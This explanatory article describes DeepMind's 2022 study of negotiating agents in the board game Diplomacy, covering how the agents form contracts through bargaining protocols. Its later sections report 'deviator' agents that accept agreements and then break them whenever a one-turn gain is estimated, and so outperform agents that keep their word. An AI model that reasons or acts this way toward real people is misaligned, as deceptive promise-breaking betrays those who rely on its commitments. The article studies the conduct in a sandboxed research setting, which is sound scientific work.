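# How DeepMind's Diplomacy agents keep, break and enforce agreements

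## The game, the agents and the question

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers in the years before the First World War. Its designer, Allan Calhamer, put it on sale in 1959. The game uses no dice, and players advance mainly by getting others to help them. Anyone who promises help is free to withhold it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on the game since the 1980s.

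In December 2022, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, an experimental study of promises of this kind. They took programs that already played the game without talking and gave them a way to agree on their next moves. They then measured what happened when some programs broke these agreements and others retaliated. Researchers call such programs agents, meaning systems that observe a situation and choose actions in it.

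### How the game works

The board is a map of Europe on which 34 provinces count as supply centres. Six of the powers start with three centres each, Russia starts with four, and the other twelve start unowned. A power may keep one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a player wins outright with 18 centres, a majority, and the surviving players can also agree to share a draw.

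At the start of each turn, players have 15 minutes (30 on the first turn) to talk openly or in private. Every player then secretly writes an order for each of their units. All the orders are revealed at once and take effect simultaneously. Chance plays no part after the players draw their countries, so the orders and the rules fully determine the next position.

All units have equal strength, and a province has room for only one, so a unit cannot push into a defended province without support. Support is an order for a nearby unit to give up its own move and add its strength to another unit's. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a player may support their own units or another player's, and the other player cannot refuse the support.

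An example from the research literature shows why this makes players depend on each other. France orders its army in Paris to move to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same province. The strengths are equal, so both armies stay where they were. If France also orders its unit in Marseilles to support the move, France has a strength of two against Germany's one and takes Burgundy. Germany's Munich army cannot prevent this, but Italy can by ordering a move from Piedmont against Marseilles, which "cuts" the French support and makes the strengths in Burgundy equal again. Italy has to write that order before it sees what France has done, so if Germany wants help, it has to ask during the talks.

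### Why the talk is cheap

The rules will not hold Italy to its answer. In Renegade Game Studios' wording, discussions and even written agreements "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". Economists call such communication cheap talk, meaning that speakers give up nothing to send a message and are not bound by it.

The same rulebook gives a small example of this in a passage on blocked moves. The Russian player has told Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, so Germany orders its army from Berlin into Prussia and its fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Russia instead orders its army to stay. The German army cannot enter Prussia, the fleet cannot enter Berlin behind it, and all three units stay where they are. The rules do not penalize Russia, though the German player may remember this next turn.

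In press Diplomacy, players communicate before each round of moves, and in no-press Diplomacy they do not. Kramár and colleagues point out that the two games are otherwise the same, since every player may still make any legal move. Communication changes play only if it leads someone to write different orders, which it can do because players' interests overlap for a time. Germany and Italy may both want France out of Burgundy, for example, and then an Italian promise gives Germany accurate information. A promise is informative to the extent that the speaker has a reason to keep it, and that reason can disappear from one turn to the next.

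### Agents that play without talking

For decades Diplomacy programs ran on hand-written rules and played far worse than people, partly because the game is so large. A turn offers between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders, while a turn in chess offers fewer than 100 moves. The breakthrough was DipNet, a neural network that Paquette and colleagues trained in 2019 on about 150,000 human games to predict the orders a human would write. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself towards whatever wins, but DipNet did not improve significantly.

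Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, found a form of reinforcement learning that did work. Six of them later contributed to the 2022 study, which reused the networks from this line of research. A policy gives the probability of each action a player could take in a given board position, where an action is a set of orders for all the player's units. A value function estimates each player's chance of winning from that position.

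The networks first learned to imitate human players from an equal mix of press and no-press games, though they saw only the moves and none of the conversation. On no-press games reserved for testing, the policy correctly predicted 62% of single orders when it knew the earlier orders of the same turn, and 31% of whole turns. Reinforcement learning followed, using a method that Anthony and colleagues call best response policy iteration. A best response is the action that does best against a given way of playing. In each round, the agents played one another, choosing every action as an approximate best response to an existing policy. The researchers then trained a new policy to predict those improved actions and a new value function to predict how the games ended, and repeated the process with both.

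Training could go in circles, as it would in rock-paper-scissors if each new player learned only to beat the last one. To avoid this, some variants of the method drew the opponents' moves from a randomly chosen earlier version of the policy. But even the simplest variant, which responded only to the latest policy, kept improving, and nearly every saved version beat all of its predecessors.

### Sampled Best Response, step by step

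Diplomacy has too many legal actions to compute an exact best response, so Anthony and colleagues instead used a procedure called Sampled Best Response (SBR). All the agents in the 2022 study choose their moves with SBR or a modified form of it. For one player in one position, it works as follows.

1. Sample a few guesses at what the other six players will do, by drawing a set of orders for each of them from the policy. Training used two such guesses.
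2. Sample a number of candidate actions for the player whose turn it is to choose. Training used 16.
3. Combine every candidate with every guess and apply the rules for one turn, which gives a definite next position each time.
4. Let the value function estimate the player's chance of winning in each of these positions, and average the estimates for each candidate.
5. Play the candidate with the highest average.

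In symbols, with B guesses b₁, …, b_B about the others, the score of a candidate c for player i in position s is

Q(c) = (1/B) × [V_i(T(s, c, b₁)) + … + V_i(T(s, c, b_B))],

where T gives the next position and V_i is the estimated chance that player i wins from it.

The contest for Burgundy illustrates this, with invented values. Suppose SBR is choosing France's orders from three candidates and has drawn two guesses about the other powers' orders. Germany moves from Munich to Burgundy in both. Italy stays in Piedmont in the first and attacks Marseilles in the second.

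| France's candidate action | Value if Italy stays | Value if Italy attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris moves to Burgundy, Marseilles holds | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Paris moves to Burgundy, Marseilles supports | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Both units hold | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The unsupported move ends in a standoff whatever Italy does. The supported move succeeds in one case and fails in the other. Holding lets Germany enter Burgundy. SBR picks the supported move, which scores 0.17.

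Suppose Italy has promised to stay out of Marseilles, and France's agent treats the promise as reliable. The agent would then sample only guesses in which Italy stays where it is, and its estimate for the supported move would rise to 0.20. An agreement can therefore affect the calculations of agents that never learned to talk by changing which moves they sample for the others, for themselves, or for both.

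SBR looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value function to estimate how the rest of the game will go. The networks take in the board, the recent orders, the season, the country and the number of units due for building or removal, but they have no input for promises. If a player breaks an agreement and the victim spends the next ten turns taking revenge, the value function can't account for that revenge on the turn when the break happens. Its estimate falls only afterwards, as the player's position on the board gets worse.

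### How strong the 2020 agents were

Anthony and colleagues tested their agents by playing one agent against six copies of another. A win scored 1, and if a game reached a time limit, the survivors split the point equally. Seven equal players would each average 14.3%. A single agent of their strongest variant scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, a moderate gain that is perhaps to be expected in a game where nobody gets far without help. In the reverse match, a single DipNet scored only 0.8% against six of the new agents.

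Those scores come from the networks playing directly. The researchers also tested the trained networks with a more compute-intensive version of SBR choosing their moves. Against six copies of the strongest training variant's network, the simplest variant's network scored 10.9% on its own and 31.4% with SBR.

The agents cooperated to some extent even without communicating. After reinforcement learning, they supported other players' attacks more often but other players' defences less often, and neighbouring powers spent a smaller share of the time at peace.

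The agents were also exploitable. A policy's exploitability is the margin by which an opponent adapted to it can beat a table of players who all use it. To estimate it, Anthony and colleagues set one SBR player, tuned to respond to a given agent, against six copies of that agent. The strongest of these exploiters won up to 48% of the time, more than three times an even share. Training reduced the success of exploiters that used only a few samples of the agent's moves, but it hardly changed the strongest exploit the researchers could find. These tests give only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better exploiter might exist.

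These figures are for networks from 2020, and other groups have since trained no-press agents by other methods. They are still relevant to the later experiments on agreements because they show that agents that were strong for their time could lose badly to an opponent with a good model of their next move. An agreement about the next move gives the opponent part of that model.

### What the 2022 study asked

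Kramár and colleagues wanted to know under what conditions agents keep agreements that they are free to break. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), their plain-language account, describes the game as a sandbox for this question, where a false promise has no consequences outside the game. Each agreement is a contract that limits the actions two players may take in the next turn. A deviation is an action that breaks a contract the player has accepted.

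The study compares a small set of agent types, which all share the same policy and value function.

| Agent | What it does | Source of its conduct towards contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-communicating agent | Plays by SBR and makes no contracts | None needed |
| Baseline Negotiator | Makes contracts and always keeps them | Hand-written |
| Simple Deviator | Makes contracts, then chooses its action as if it had made none | Hand-written |
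| Conditional Deviator | Assumes its partners will keep their contracts and breaks its own whenever it estimates a gain for the next turn | Hand-written |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its contracts, but makes no more with a player who has broken one with it | Hand-written |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its contracts; once a player has broken one with it, also tries to lower that player's chance of winning | Hand-written |
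| Learned Deviator | Keeps its contracts until the position passes two thresholds, then acts as a Conditional Deviator | Hand-written, with two tuned numbers |

The last column matters for interpreting the results. The researchers trained the policy and value function by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in a game without agreements, so training never rewarded an agent for keeping or breaking a promise. They then froze both functions for all the main experiments. They wrote the rules for proposing, accepting and breaking contracts themselves, as well as the rules for responding to a break. The only partial exception is the Learned Deviator, whose two thresholds come from a grid search. The researchers tried a range of combinations and kept the one that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents.

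No agent in the study discovered deal-breaking through its own training. Kramár and colleagues write that the Learned Deviator "learns" and "adapts", which is true in a loose sense but can mislead, because the search adjusted two numbers in an existing rule for breaking deals. The researchers list the fixed networks among the study's limitations, along with their decision to design the negotiation separately from the play.

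The experiments measure whether one way of treating agreements wins more games than another. The results indicate which conduct an agent would have an incentive to adopt if it could learn. They cannot show whether a learning agent would actually arrive at that conduct, because the networks in the experiments are frozen.

### How to read a winrate ratio

In the main experiments, k of the seven players are agents of one type and the other 7 − k are agents of a second type, with k running from 1 to 6. Kramár and colleagues played 10,000 games for each mixture and reported a winrate ratio, which is the first type's average winrate divided by the second type's in the same games. A ratio of 1 means neither type has an advantage.

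A ratio is easy to misread as a winrate, and turning one into the other takes a line of algebra. Let each of the 7 − k players win a share w of the games, so that each of the k players wins rw, where r is the ratio. If one win is shared out per game, the shares of all seven players add up to 1:

k × rw + (7 − k) × w = 1, and so w = 1/(kr + 7 − k).

Each of the k players then wins r/(kr + 7 − k) of the games. A lone player with a ratio of 3 wins 3/9 of them, or about 33%, compared with an even share of 14.3%, and each of the six others wins about 11%. If some games end with no winner, all the winrates shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same.

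The number of players of each type makes a large difference, as the formula shows for a few cases.

| Ratio r | Winrate of each when k = 1 | When k = 3 | When k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7% | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 23.1% | 15.8% |

When six of the seven players are of the favoured type, a ratio of 3 puts each of them only 1.5 percentage points above an even share of wins. They can take wins from just one player, and the ratio is high mostly because that player wins only about 5% of games. A lone player of the favoured type with the same ratio wins more than twice an even share.

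The two readings diverge widely in the 2020 results. One new agent playing against six copies of DipNet scored 19.4%, about 1.4 times the 13.4% that the copies averaged. When six new agents played against one DipNet, they averaged about 20 times its score. This second ratio is very imprecise because DipNet scored only 0.8%, with a margin of error of half a percentage point, so anything from about 13 to 55 would fit the data.

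## What an agreement is and how the agents reach one

The agents in the 2022 study negotiate by exchanging offers in a fixed format, not in sentences. Each offer sets out which moves two players may make in the coming turn. The agreement's meaning is exact, so anyone who sees the orders at the end of the turn can check whether both players kept it. Researchers sometimes call this form of the game restricted press, to distinguish it from the game in which people talk freely.

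### Contracts as sets of allowed actions

Let A_i be the set of all legal actions of player i in the current position, where an action is still a full set of orders for all the player's units. A contract between players i and j is a pair

D = (R_i, R_j),

in which R_i is a subset of A_i and R_j is a subset of A_j. Player i agrees to take its next action from R_i, and player j agrees to take its own from R_j. An action outside the agreed subset violates the contract.

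Bachrach and Kramár illustrate this with a contract between two players, Red and Green. Red may not move its unit from the Ruhr to Burgundy and must move its unit from Piedmont to Marseilles. Green must move its unit from Brest to Gascony. R_Red contains every set of Red orders that meets both of Red's conditions, whatever orders Red gives its other units.

The contract format leaves out much of what human players promise one another. All the contracts in the study cover only the next turn, so a lasting alliance requires a new contract each turn. A contract has exactly two parties, no conditions ("if Germany attacks you, I will help"), and no penalty for breaking it.

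The study uses two kinds of contract. One, the Peace contract, is a general promise of non-aggression. A player violates it only if one of its units tries to move into a province that the partner's units occupy, tries to enter or stay in a supply centre that the partner owns, or helps another unit do either.

In the contest for Burgundy, a Peace contract between France and Italy would rule out the Italian attack on Marseilles, a French supply centre, so France could rely on Marseilles to support its army. A Peace contract between France and Germany would still allow both countries to order armies into Burgundy, because Burgundy is empty and has no supply centre. A Peace contract also does not oblige either side to help the other.

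The second kind of contract fixes every order. R_i and R_j each contain a single action, so D = ({a_i}, {a_j}), and each player knows what the other has agreed to do with every unit. The contract can include active help, such as an Italian army supporting a French attack, but it leaves neither party room to adjust its orders.

### How an agent keeps a contract

Since the networks have no input for contracts, Kramár and colleagues apply a contract from outside, by removing the forbidden actions from the policy and rescaling the rest. If π_i(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, the restricted policy gives

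π_i(a) / (the sum of π_i over all actions in R_i) if a is in R_i, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Italy's policy gives 50% to attacking Marseilles, 30% to staying in Piedmont and 20% to moving to Tyrolia. A Peace contract with France removes the attack. The other two probabilities double so that they add up to 100%, giving 60% to staying and 40% to moving. The network does not change, and neither do the relative odds of the allowed actions.

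An agent that keeps its contracts then chooses its action with SBR, but it draws its own candidate actions from its restricted policy and its guesses about the partner's actions from the partner's restricted policy. Restricting its own candidates leaves the agent fewer choices, but knowing the partner's restrictions helps it predict the coming turn. A contract is worth making if the better information and the change in the partner's behavior together outweigh the lost choices.

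An agent with several contracts may take only the actions that all of them allow. If a contract leaves it only one action, it plays that action without running SBR. The Baseline Negotiator always behaves this way.

### Mutual Proposal: peace or no peace

Agents find partners and settle the terms of a contract through a protocol, which is the set of messages they can use to negotiate. The simpler of the two protocols in the study is the Mutual Proposal protocol, which allows only one possible contract between any two players in a given position. In the experiments this is the Peace contract. Each player chooses which of the other six to propose it to. If two players propose it to each other, they have an agreement; otherwise they don't. A player can be at peace with several others in the same turn.

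An agent decides whether to propose a contract by comparing the coming turn with and without it. Kramár and colleagues call this method Restriction Simulation Sampling (RSS).

1. Draw a number of complete sets of orders for all seven players from the ordinary, unrestricted policy. Apply the rules to each set and average the agent's estimated chance of winning in the positions that result. This is the value without an agreement.
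2. Go through the same sets again and look at the orders of the two prospective partners. Keep the orders that respect the peace and redraw those that violate it. Average the agent's estimated chance of winning again. This is the value with an agreement.
3. Propose the contract if the second value is higher than the first.

The agent reuses the sets of orders in step 2 to reduce noise. If it drew new ones, the two averages would differ partly because the other five players happened to move differently. Suppose the agent draws 100 sets of orders and both partners already respect the peace in 80 of them. Those 80 contribute the same amount to both averages, so the comparison depends only on the 20 sets that the contract would change.

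An agent that uses RSS considers only its own chance of winning. It doesn't need to estimate its partner's, because the partner runs the same test and the contract takes effect only if both expect to gain. RSS evaluates each contract as though no other contracts would be made, although an agent may end up with several at once. It would miss, for example, that France might gain much less from peace with Germany if it were also at peace with Italy and had nowhere left to attack.

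### Propose-Choose: competing for a partner

The Propose-Choose protocol lets agents negotiate the terms of an agreement. In the experiments, each contract specifies every order for both players. In the Propose phase of each turn, each player may offer one contract to each other player. In the Choose phase, each player picks one contract from those it has offered or received. Two players reach an agreement only if they pick the same contract.

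A player can therefore have at most one partner per turn, and seven players can make at most three contracts. An agent that wants an agreement with Italy has to compete with every other agent that wants one. An offer that mostly benefits the proposer will probably fail, because Italy is likely to have a better offer from another player.

Two players who want to deal with each other can still fail to reach an agreement if each picks its own offer. To reduce this risk, the researchers let a player indicate that it would accept either of the two contracts between itself and its chosen partner. If both players do so but rank the two contracts differently, the program picks one at random.

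Choosing a contract is much harder here than under Mutual Proposal. If each side had 1,000 legal actions, there would be a million possible contracts, and real positions often allow far more. The agents need a way to find a few promising contracts and judge which of them the other side would accept.

### The Nash Bargaining Solution

For the second task, Kramár and colleagues use the Nash Bargaining Solution, a standard idea from game theory named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from what each side would get if the two failed to agree, which negotiators often call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. Let these no-deal values be q_i and q_j, and let a contract D give the two sides values v_i(D) and v_j(D). The solution is the contract that maximizes the product of the two gains:

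(v_i(D) − q_i) × (v_j(D) − q_j).

A gain below zero counts as zero, so a contract that leaves either side worse off than no deal scores zero. For a given total gain, the product of the two sides' gains is largest when the gains are equal.

In an invented example, France and Italy are considering three contracts. Without a deal, France has an estimated 17% chance of winning and Italy 14%. In all three contracts, France takes Burgundy with support from Marseilles. In contract A, the Italian army moves from Piedmont, on the French border, to Tyrolia. In contract B, it stays in Piedmont and a French fleet withdraws from the Italian coast. In contract C, it stays in Piedmont and France lets an Italian fleet take Spain, an unowned supply centre.

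| Contract | France's chance | Italy's chance | France's gain (points) | Italy's gain (points) | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Italy leaves the border | 24% | 15% | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| B: France withdraws a fleet | 20% | 17% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C: Italy takes Spain | 18% | 20% | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

France would prefer A, which also has the largest total gain, and Italy would prefer C. The Nash Bargaining Solution selects B, which has the highest product of the two powers' gains and gives both a clear reason to accept.

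Kramár and colleagues justify this choice with three properties of the solution. It never selects a contract if another would be better for both sides. It does not depend on the units in which either side measures its gains, so doubling all of Italy's numbers would double every product and leave B in first place. It also treats the two sides alike when their possibilities are alike. Nash's proof that only one solution is possible also needs a fourth condition, that removing contracts nobody would have chosen does not affect the choice.

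Agents also have a practical reason to look for balanced contracts, because in this protocol even an excellent contract gains an agent nothing if the partner turns it down. The product is a rough guide to which contracts are both valuable and likely to be accepted, even though the agents do not aim for fairness.

### What no deal means when there are rivals

The example assumed that Italy's only alternative to a deal with France was to play without a contract. But in a seven-player game, Italy could make a deal with Austria instead. Researchers have studied this problem in exchange networks, where people can trade only with those they are connected to and each may be limited to one partner.

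*Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) explains the two-person case first. Two players can share one unit of value if they agree, and have alternatives worth α₁ and α₂ if they do not. The surplus from agreeing is 1 − (α₁ + α₂), and the Nash solution gives each player their alternative plus half of that surplus. With alternatives of 0.2 and 0.4, the surplus is 0.4, so the players receive 0.4 and 0.6. In a network, each player's alternative is the best deal available with another player, which depends on that other player's own alternatives.

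Suppose Italy in the example could get a contract with Austria that would raise its chance of winning to 16%. Its no-deal value in the talks with France then rises from 14% to 16%. Contract A would now leave Italy worse off than no deal with France, so it scores zero. Contract B gives gains of 3 and 1, for a product of 3. Contract C gives gains of 1 and 4, for a product of 4, and now ranks first. Italy gets better terms from France because it could make a deal with Austria instead, even if it never signs one.

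Before making any offers, the agents estimate these alternatives by simulating the bargaining among all seven players. They start with the no-deal values that ignore rivals. In each round, every pair of players settles on the contract with the highest product of the two players' gains. Each player then revises its no-deal value towards each partner by comparing it with the best deal it could get from the others. The pairs use the revised values to find new best contracts, and the process repeats.

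The simulated players could all abandon one partner for another in the same round and then all switch back in the next. To prevent this, the researchers apply a damping factor, which moves each estimate only part of the way towards its new value. They compare their procedure with a similar one in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010). That paper proves that its process settles even when the damping varies over time or between players. When the players have unequal bargaining power, however, a modified version of the process may take exponentially long to settle. These results support the general approach but do not guarantee that it works in Diplomacy, where the agents choose from a limited sample of contracts and cannot divide the gains as finely as they like.

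### Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling, step by step

The full negotiation method for Propose-Choose is called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling (MBDS). An agent decides what to offer a particular partner as follows.

1. Sample many candidate actions for itself and for the partner from the unrestricted policy, along with a set of guesses about what all the players will do.
2. Find the action that is best for each side on its own. Estimate both players' chances of winning if they play these two actions, and use the results as the initial no-deal values.
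3. Rank each side's candidate actions by a score that counts the interests of both players, and keep only the best few.
4. Pair every remaining action of one side with every remaining action of the other. Ten actions on each side would give 100 candidate contracts.
5. Adjust the no-deal values for rival partners by simulating the bargaining.
6. Offer the partner the contract with the highest product of gains.

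The third step is needed because an agent that kept only its own best actions would rarely find one that helps the partner. For a candidate action c of the proposer i, the score is

Q_i(c) + β × (q_i / q_j) × Q_j(c),

where Q_i(c) and Q_j(c) are the estimated chances of winning for the proposer and the partner if the proposer plays c. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the partner's interests get. The ratio q_i / q_j puts the two players on the same scale. If the proposer has a 30% chance of winning and the partner only 5%, the ratio is 6, and a gain of one point for the weak partner counts as six points before β reduces it. Otherwise, the small changes in a weak player's chances would hardly affect the ranking, and strong and weak players would find it hard to make deals.

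In the Choose phase, the agent calculates the Nash product of each proposed contract that involves it, using the adjusted no-deal values. If any product is positive, the agent finds the contract with the highest product for each possible partner, then picks whichever of these is best for itself. If none is positive, it picks the contract that is best for itself among those it still prefers to no deal.

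Two features of MBDS affect how far its results extend to other settings. First, its candidate actions all come from a policy trained for the game without communication, so it can combine two such actions into a joint plan but cannot find a plan whose individual actions that policy would almost never play. Second, all the agents share the same value function, so a proposer estimates the partner's gain with the same network the partner will use to evaluate the offer. Their estimates can still differ because they draw different samples, but the proposer has unusually good information about the partner's interests, which it would have to guess if the partner were a human or a program with different networks.

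### Agreements that nobody can break

Kramár and colleagues first tested their methods with binding contracts, which the parties cannot break. The contracts were binding only because every agent that could make one was a Baseline Negotiator, which never considers an action that its contracts forbid.

Earlier work on negotiation in Diplomacy had often started from the same assumption. One example is the 2017 Diplomacy league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which used BANDANA, a software framework for Diplomacy programs that negotiate. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes an entry to that league. Competitors wrote only the negotiating part of their programs. The same ready-made tactical program, D-Brane, chose the moves for every agent and always carried out the deals, so, as Tan notes, an agent could not gain by cheating.

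BANDANA's deals were in some ways richer than the 2022 contracts. A player could commit a unit to a particular order in a named season and year, even several turns ahead. Several powers could also agree to keep out of certain provinces in a given season, such as Belgium in the spring of 1903.

The agents differ more in how they value a deal. Agent Madoff uses hand-written formulas. It gives each province 10 points if the province has a supply centre and 1 if not, then adds 0.3 times the points of the neighbouring provinces. It also keeps a score for every other power's conduct, adding 5 points when the power supports it and subtracting 10 when the power attacks. When another player asks it to support an attack, its probability of accepting depends on this score, the strength of the players involved and how much it needs the unit elsewhere.

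These values stay fixed throughout the game, so Agent Madoff cannot detect when a province has become decisive in a particular position. RSS and MBDS simulate the next turn under a proposed contract and use a trained value function to estimate how the resulting positions affect each player's chance of winning. Unlike a Baseline Negotiator, however, Agent Madoff considers past conduct when it evaluates an offer.

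### Negotiators against silent agents

The researchers tested binding contracts in games where one to six players were Baseline Negotiators and the rest were non-communicating agents. The two types differed only in their ability to make contracts. The researchers tested the two protocols separately and ran 10,000 games for each ratio of negotiators to non-communicating agents.

A single negotiator cannot reach an agreement, because the silent agents never propose or choose a contract. It always falls back on ordinary SBR and plays exactly as they do, so its ratio should be 1, apart from random variation. The number of possible negotiating pairs rises from one with two negotiators to fifteen with six. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators under both protocols, as one would expect if it came from the contracts.

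The negotiators' advantage was largest in games with six negotiators and one silent agent, where their average winrate was 2.49 times the silent agent's under Propose-Choose and 1.56 times under Mutual Proposal. With one win shared among the players in each game, these ratios correspond to the following winrates.

| Players at the table | Each negotiator wins | Each silent agent wins |
|---|---|---|
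| Seven silent agents | – | 14.3% |
| Six negotiators with Peace contracts, one silent agent | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Six negotiators with fully specified contracts, one silent agent | 15.6% | 6.3% |
| Seven negotiators | 14.3% | – |

In the Propose-Choose games, each negotiator won about 1.3 percentage points more than an even share, while the silent agent won about 8 points less, a drop of more than half. The high ratio between their winrates therefore mainly reflects how badly the silent agent did. Over 10,000 games, chance could easily move the silent agent's winrate by half a point in either direction, which would put the ratio anywhere between about 2.3 and 2.7, still a clear advantage for the negotiators.

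The gap between the protocols is harder to interpret because the two groups of agents differed in how they reached agreements, in their negotiation algorithm and in their type of contract, and the experiment does not separate the three. Kramár and colleagues link the larger advantage of the Propose-Choose agents to the exact joint actions on which they agree, and add that Mutual Proposal might do better with a contract other than Peace. This explanation seems plausible, since a promise of non-aggression protects both parties but does not coordinate an attack. The researchers also helped the Propose-Choose negotiators by having them ignore the silent agents, so that they would not waste their single choice on a contract that could never take effect.

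### Where the extra wins come from

The last row of the table follows from the scoring alone. Each game has one point to award, so the seven players average a seventh of a point each, even if contracts change who gets the point.

Two players can both gain from a contract even though the game as a whole is zero-sum, because the other five lose what those two gain. Anthony and colleagues consider it a key skill in Diplomacy to make dealings with individual players positive-sum, so that the two sides together come out ahead. In contract B of the example, France and Italy each improve their chances by 3 percentage points, and the remaining powers together lose 6. The Nash Bargaining Solution covers only the two parties to the contract, so it does not count those losses.

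"Better cooperation" in these experiments means that the parties to a contract became more effective against the players outside it, which limits the comparison with cooperation in ordinary life. Kramár and colleagues introduce their work with examples such as safe driving, scheduling meetings, international trade and mediating peace, where many agreements can leave everybody better off. For example, two drivers who agree on who goes first can avoid a collision without putting anyone else at risk. A contract in Diplomacy is closer to an agreement between two firms to push a third out of a market.

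Each player nevertheless has a strong reason to negotiate. Under Propose-Choose, an agent that can't negotiate wins 6.3% of games against six that can, while those six win 15.6% each. If it could negotiate too, all seven players would be identical and would win 14.3% of games on average, the same as when none of them can negotiate.

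## Breaking an agreement, and how it differs from lying

After testing binding contracts, Kramár and colleagues let some agents sign a contract and then write any orders they chose. They built two such agents, the Simple Deviator and the Conditional Deviator, by changing only how a Baseline Negotiator chooses its orders. All three agents use the same code to decide what to propose and accept, which is RSS under the Mutual Proposal protocol and MBDS under Propose-Choose.

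### How the two deviators choose their orders

The Simple Deviator runs ordinary SBR as though it had made no agreement. It draws both its own candidate actions and its guesses about its partner's actions from the unrestricted policy, so it ignores its partner's promise as well as its own. It sometimes keeps the contract by accident, when the highest-scoring action happens to comply. This can easily happen with a Peace contract, which rules out only some attacks, but it should be much rarer under Propose-Choose, where the contract fixes every unit's order.

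The Conditional Deviator relies on its partner's promise and then checks whether it would gain by breaking its own. When it has at least one contract, it chooses its orders as follows.

1. Draw a number of guesses about what the other six players will do. Take the orders of every contract partner from that partner's restricted policy, so that the partner keeps its word in every guess. Take the orders of everyone else from the unrestricted policy.
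2. Draw candidate actions from its own unrestricted policy, score each one against the guesses as in SBR, and keep the best. Call it c*.
3. Draw a second set of candidates from its own restricted policy, which respects all of its contracts at once. Score them against the same guesses and keep the best. Call it c′.
4. Subtract one score from the other: φ = Q(c*) − Q(c′).
5. If φ is above zero, play c*. Otherwise play c′.

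Kramár and colleagues call φ the approximate immediate deviation gain. Any positive φ is enough for the agent to break a contract, so it will do so for a tenth of a percentage point as readily as for ten points. Occasionally the contracts allow c*, in which case playing it doesn't break them.

The rule probably leads to more breaches under Propose-Choose than under Mutual Proposal. A fully specified contract leaves only one action to score in step 3, and the negotiators chose it because it suited both sides, while step 2 searches many candidates for one that suits the deviator alone. The scores are also averages over a limited number of guesses, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so some of the apparent gains from deviating may not exist.

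### The incentive over one turn

France has an army in Marseilles, and Italy has one in neighboring Piedmont. Without a contract, both armies stay at the border in case the other attacks, and each country has an estimated 14% chance of winning. If both countries keep a Peace contract, France can send its army to take Spain and Italy can send its army to Tyrolia, which raises each country's estimated chance to 17%. These values and the ones that follow are invented.

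Now suppose a Conditional Deviator plays France. In all of its guesses Italy respects the peace, so Marseilles is safe. Its best permitted action is to move to Spain, which scores 0.17, but its best action overall is to march into Piedmont as the Italian army leaves, which scores 0.20. The difference φ is 0.03, so France breaks the peace.

Italy could have done the same to France by entering Marseilles. If both countries break the contract, the two armies run into each other and stay where they were, as they would without a contract. Suppose that a country's chance falls to 11% if it keeps its promise while the other breaks it. The possible outcomes are then as follows, with France's chance first.

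| | Italy keeps the peace | Italy breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| France keeps the peace | 17%, 17% | 11%, 20% |
| France breaks it | 20%, 11% | 14%, 14% |

Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. France does better by breaking the peace whether Italy keeps it (20% against 17%) or breaks it (14% against 11%), and the same holds for Italy. But if both break it, each gets 14% instead of the 17% they would get by keeping it.

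The Conditional Deviator uses only the left-hand column, since it assumes that its partner will comply. In this example the right-hand column would lead it to the same decision, but in other positions the assumption could lead it to a worse one. When two Conditional Deviators sign a contract, each chooses its orders expecting the other to comply, although the other is about to do something else.

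An agent faces no dilemma when the contract allows its best action, because it has nothing to gain from a breach. The 20% leaves out anything Italy might do later in response to France's breach, because SBR looks only one turn ahead.

### Games against agents that keep their contracts

To measure this incentive, Kramár and colleagues played one to six deviators against Baseline Negotiators under both protocols, again with 10,000 games for each mixture. The Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators. The Conditional Deviators did far better still, and Kramár and colleagues report that they won two or three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

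The paper's introduction says that deviators using "simple algorithms" win almost three times as often as agents that never break a contract. The results section reports a lead that large only for the Conditional Deviator, not the Simple Deviator. "Almost three times" is best read as the top of the range across protocols and mixtures, and "simple" as a description of both deviators' rules.

A lead of this size benefits a lone deviator much more than each of six deviators, because the six have only one Baseline Negotiator to take wins from.

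These games suit deviators unusually well, because a Baseline Negotiator keeps no record of breaches. France can march into Piedmont in one turn and sign a new peace with Italy in the next, as long as the contract still looks good to both sides given the position on the board. A human player wouldn't tolerate this for long. The results show that agents which trust unconditionally are easy to exploit, and give a rough estimate of how much, but they don't show that breaking agreements pays against a partner who reacts.

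### Two sources of gain

A deviator can gain in two ways. It can choose any action, including those it agreed not to take. It can also know something about what its partner will do, because the partner will keep its promise. Deviators differ in which of these advantages they use.

| Agent | Its own candidate actions | Its guesses about a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Non-communicating agent | Unrestricted | No partner |
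| Baseline Negotiator | Restricted by the contract | Partner complies |
| Simple Deviator | Unrestricted | Partner may do anything |
| Conditional Deviator | Unrestricted and restricted, whichever scores higher | Partner complies |

The Simple Deviator won more often than the Baseline Negotiator, even though it plans as if its partner had promised nothing. In these games, then, being free to break an agreement was worth more than taking the partner's promises into account. The Conditional Deviator does both, and its larger lead over the Baseline Negotiator gives a rough idea of how much accounting for those promises adds. For example, it can send the Marseilles army away, where a Simple Deviator might leave it at home to meet an attack that isn't coming.

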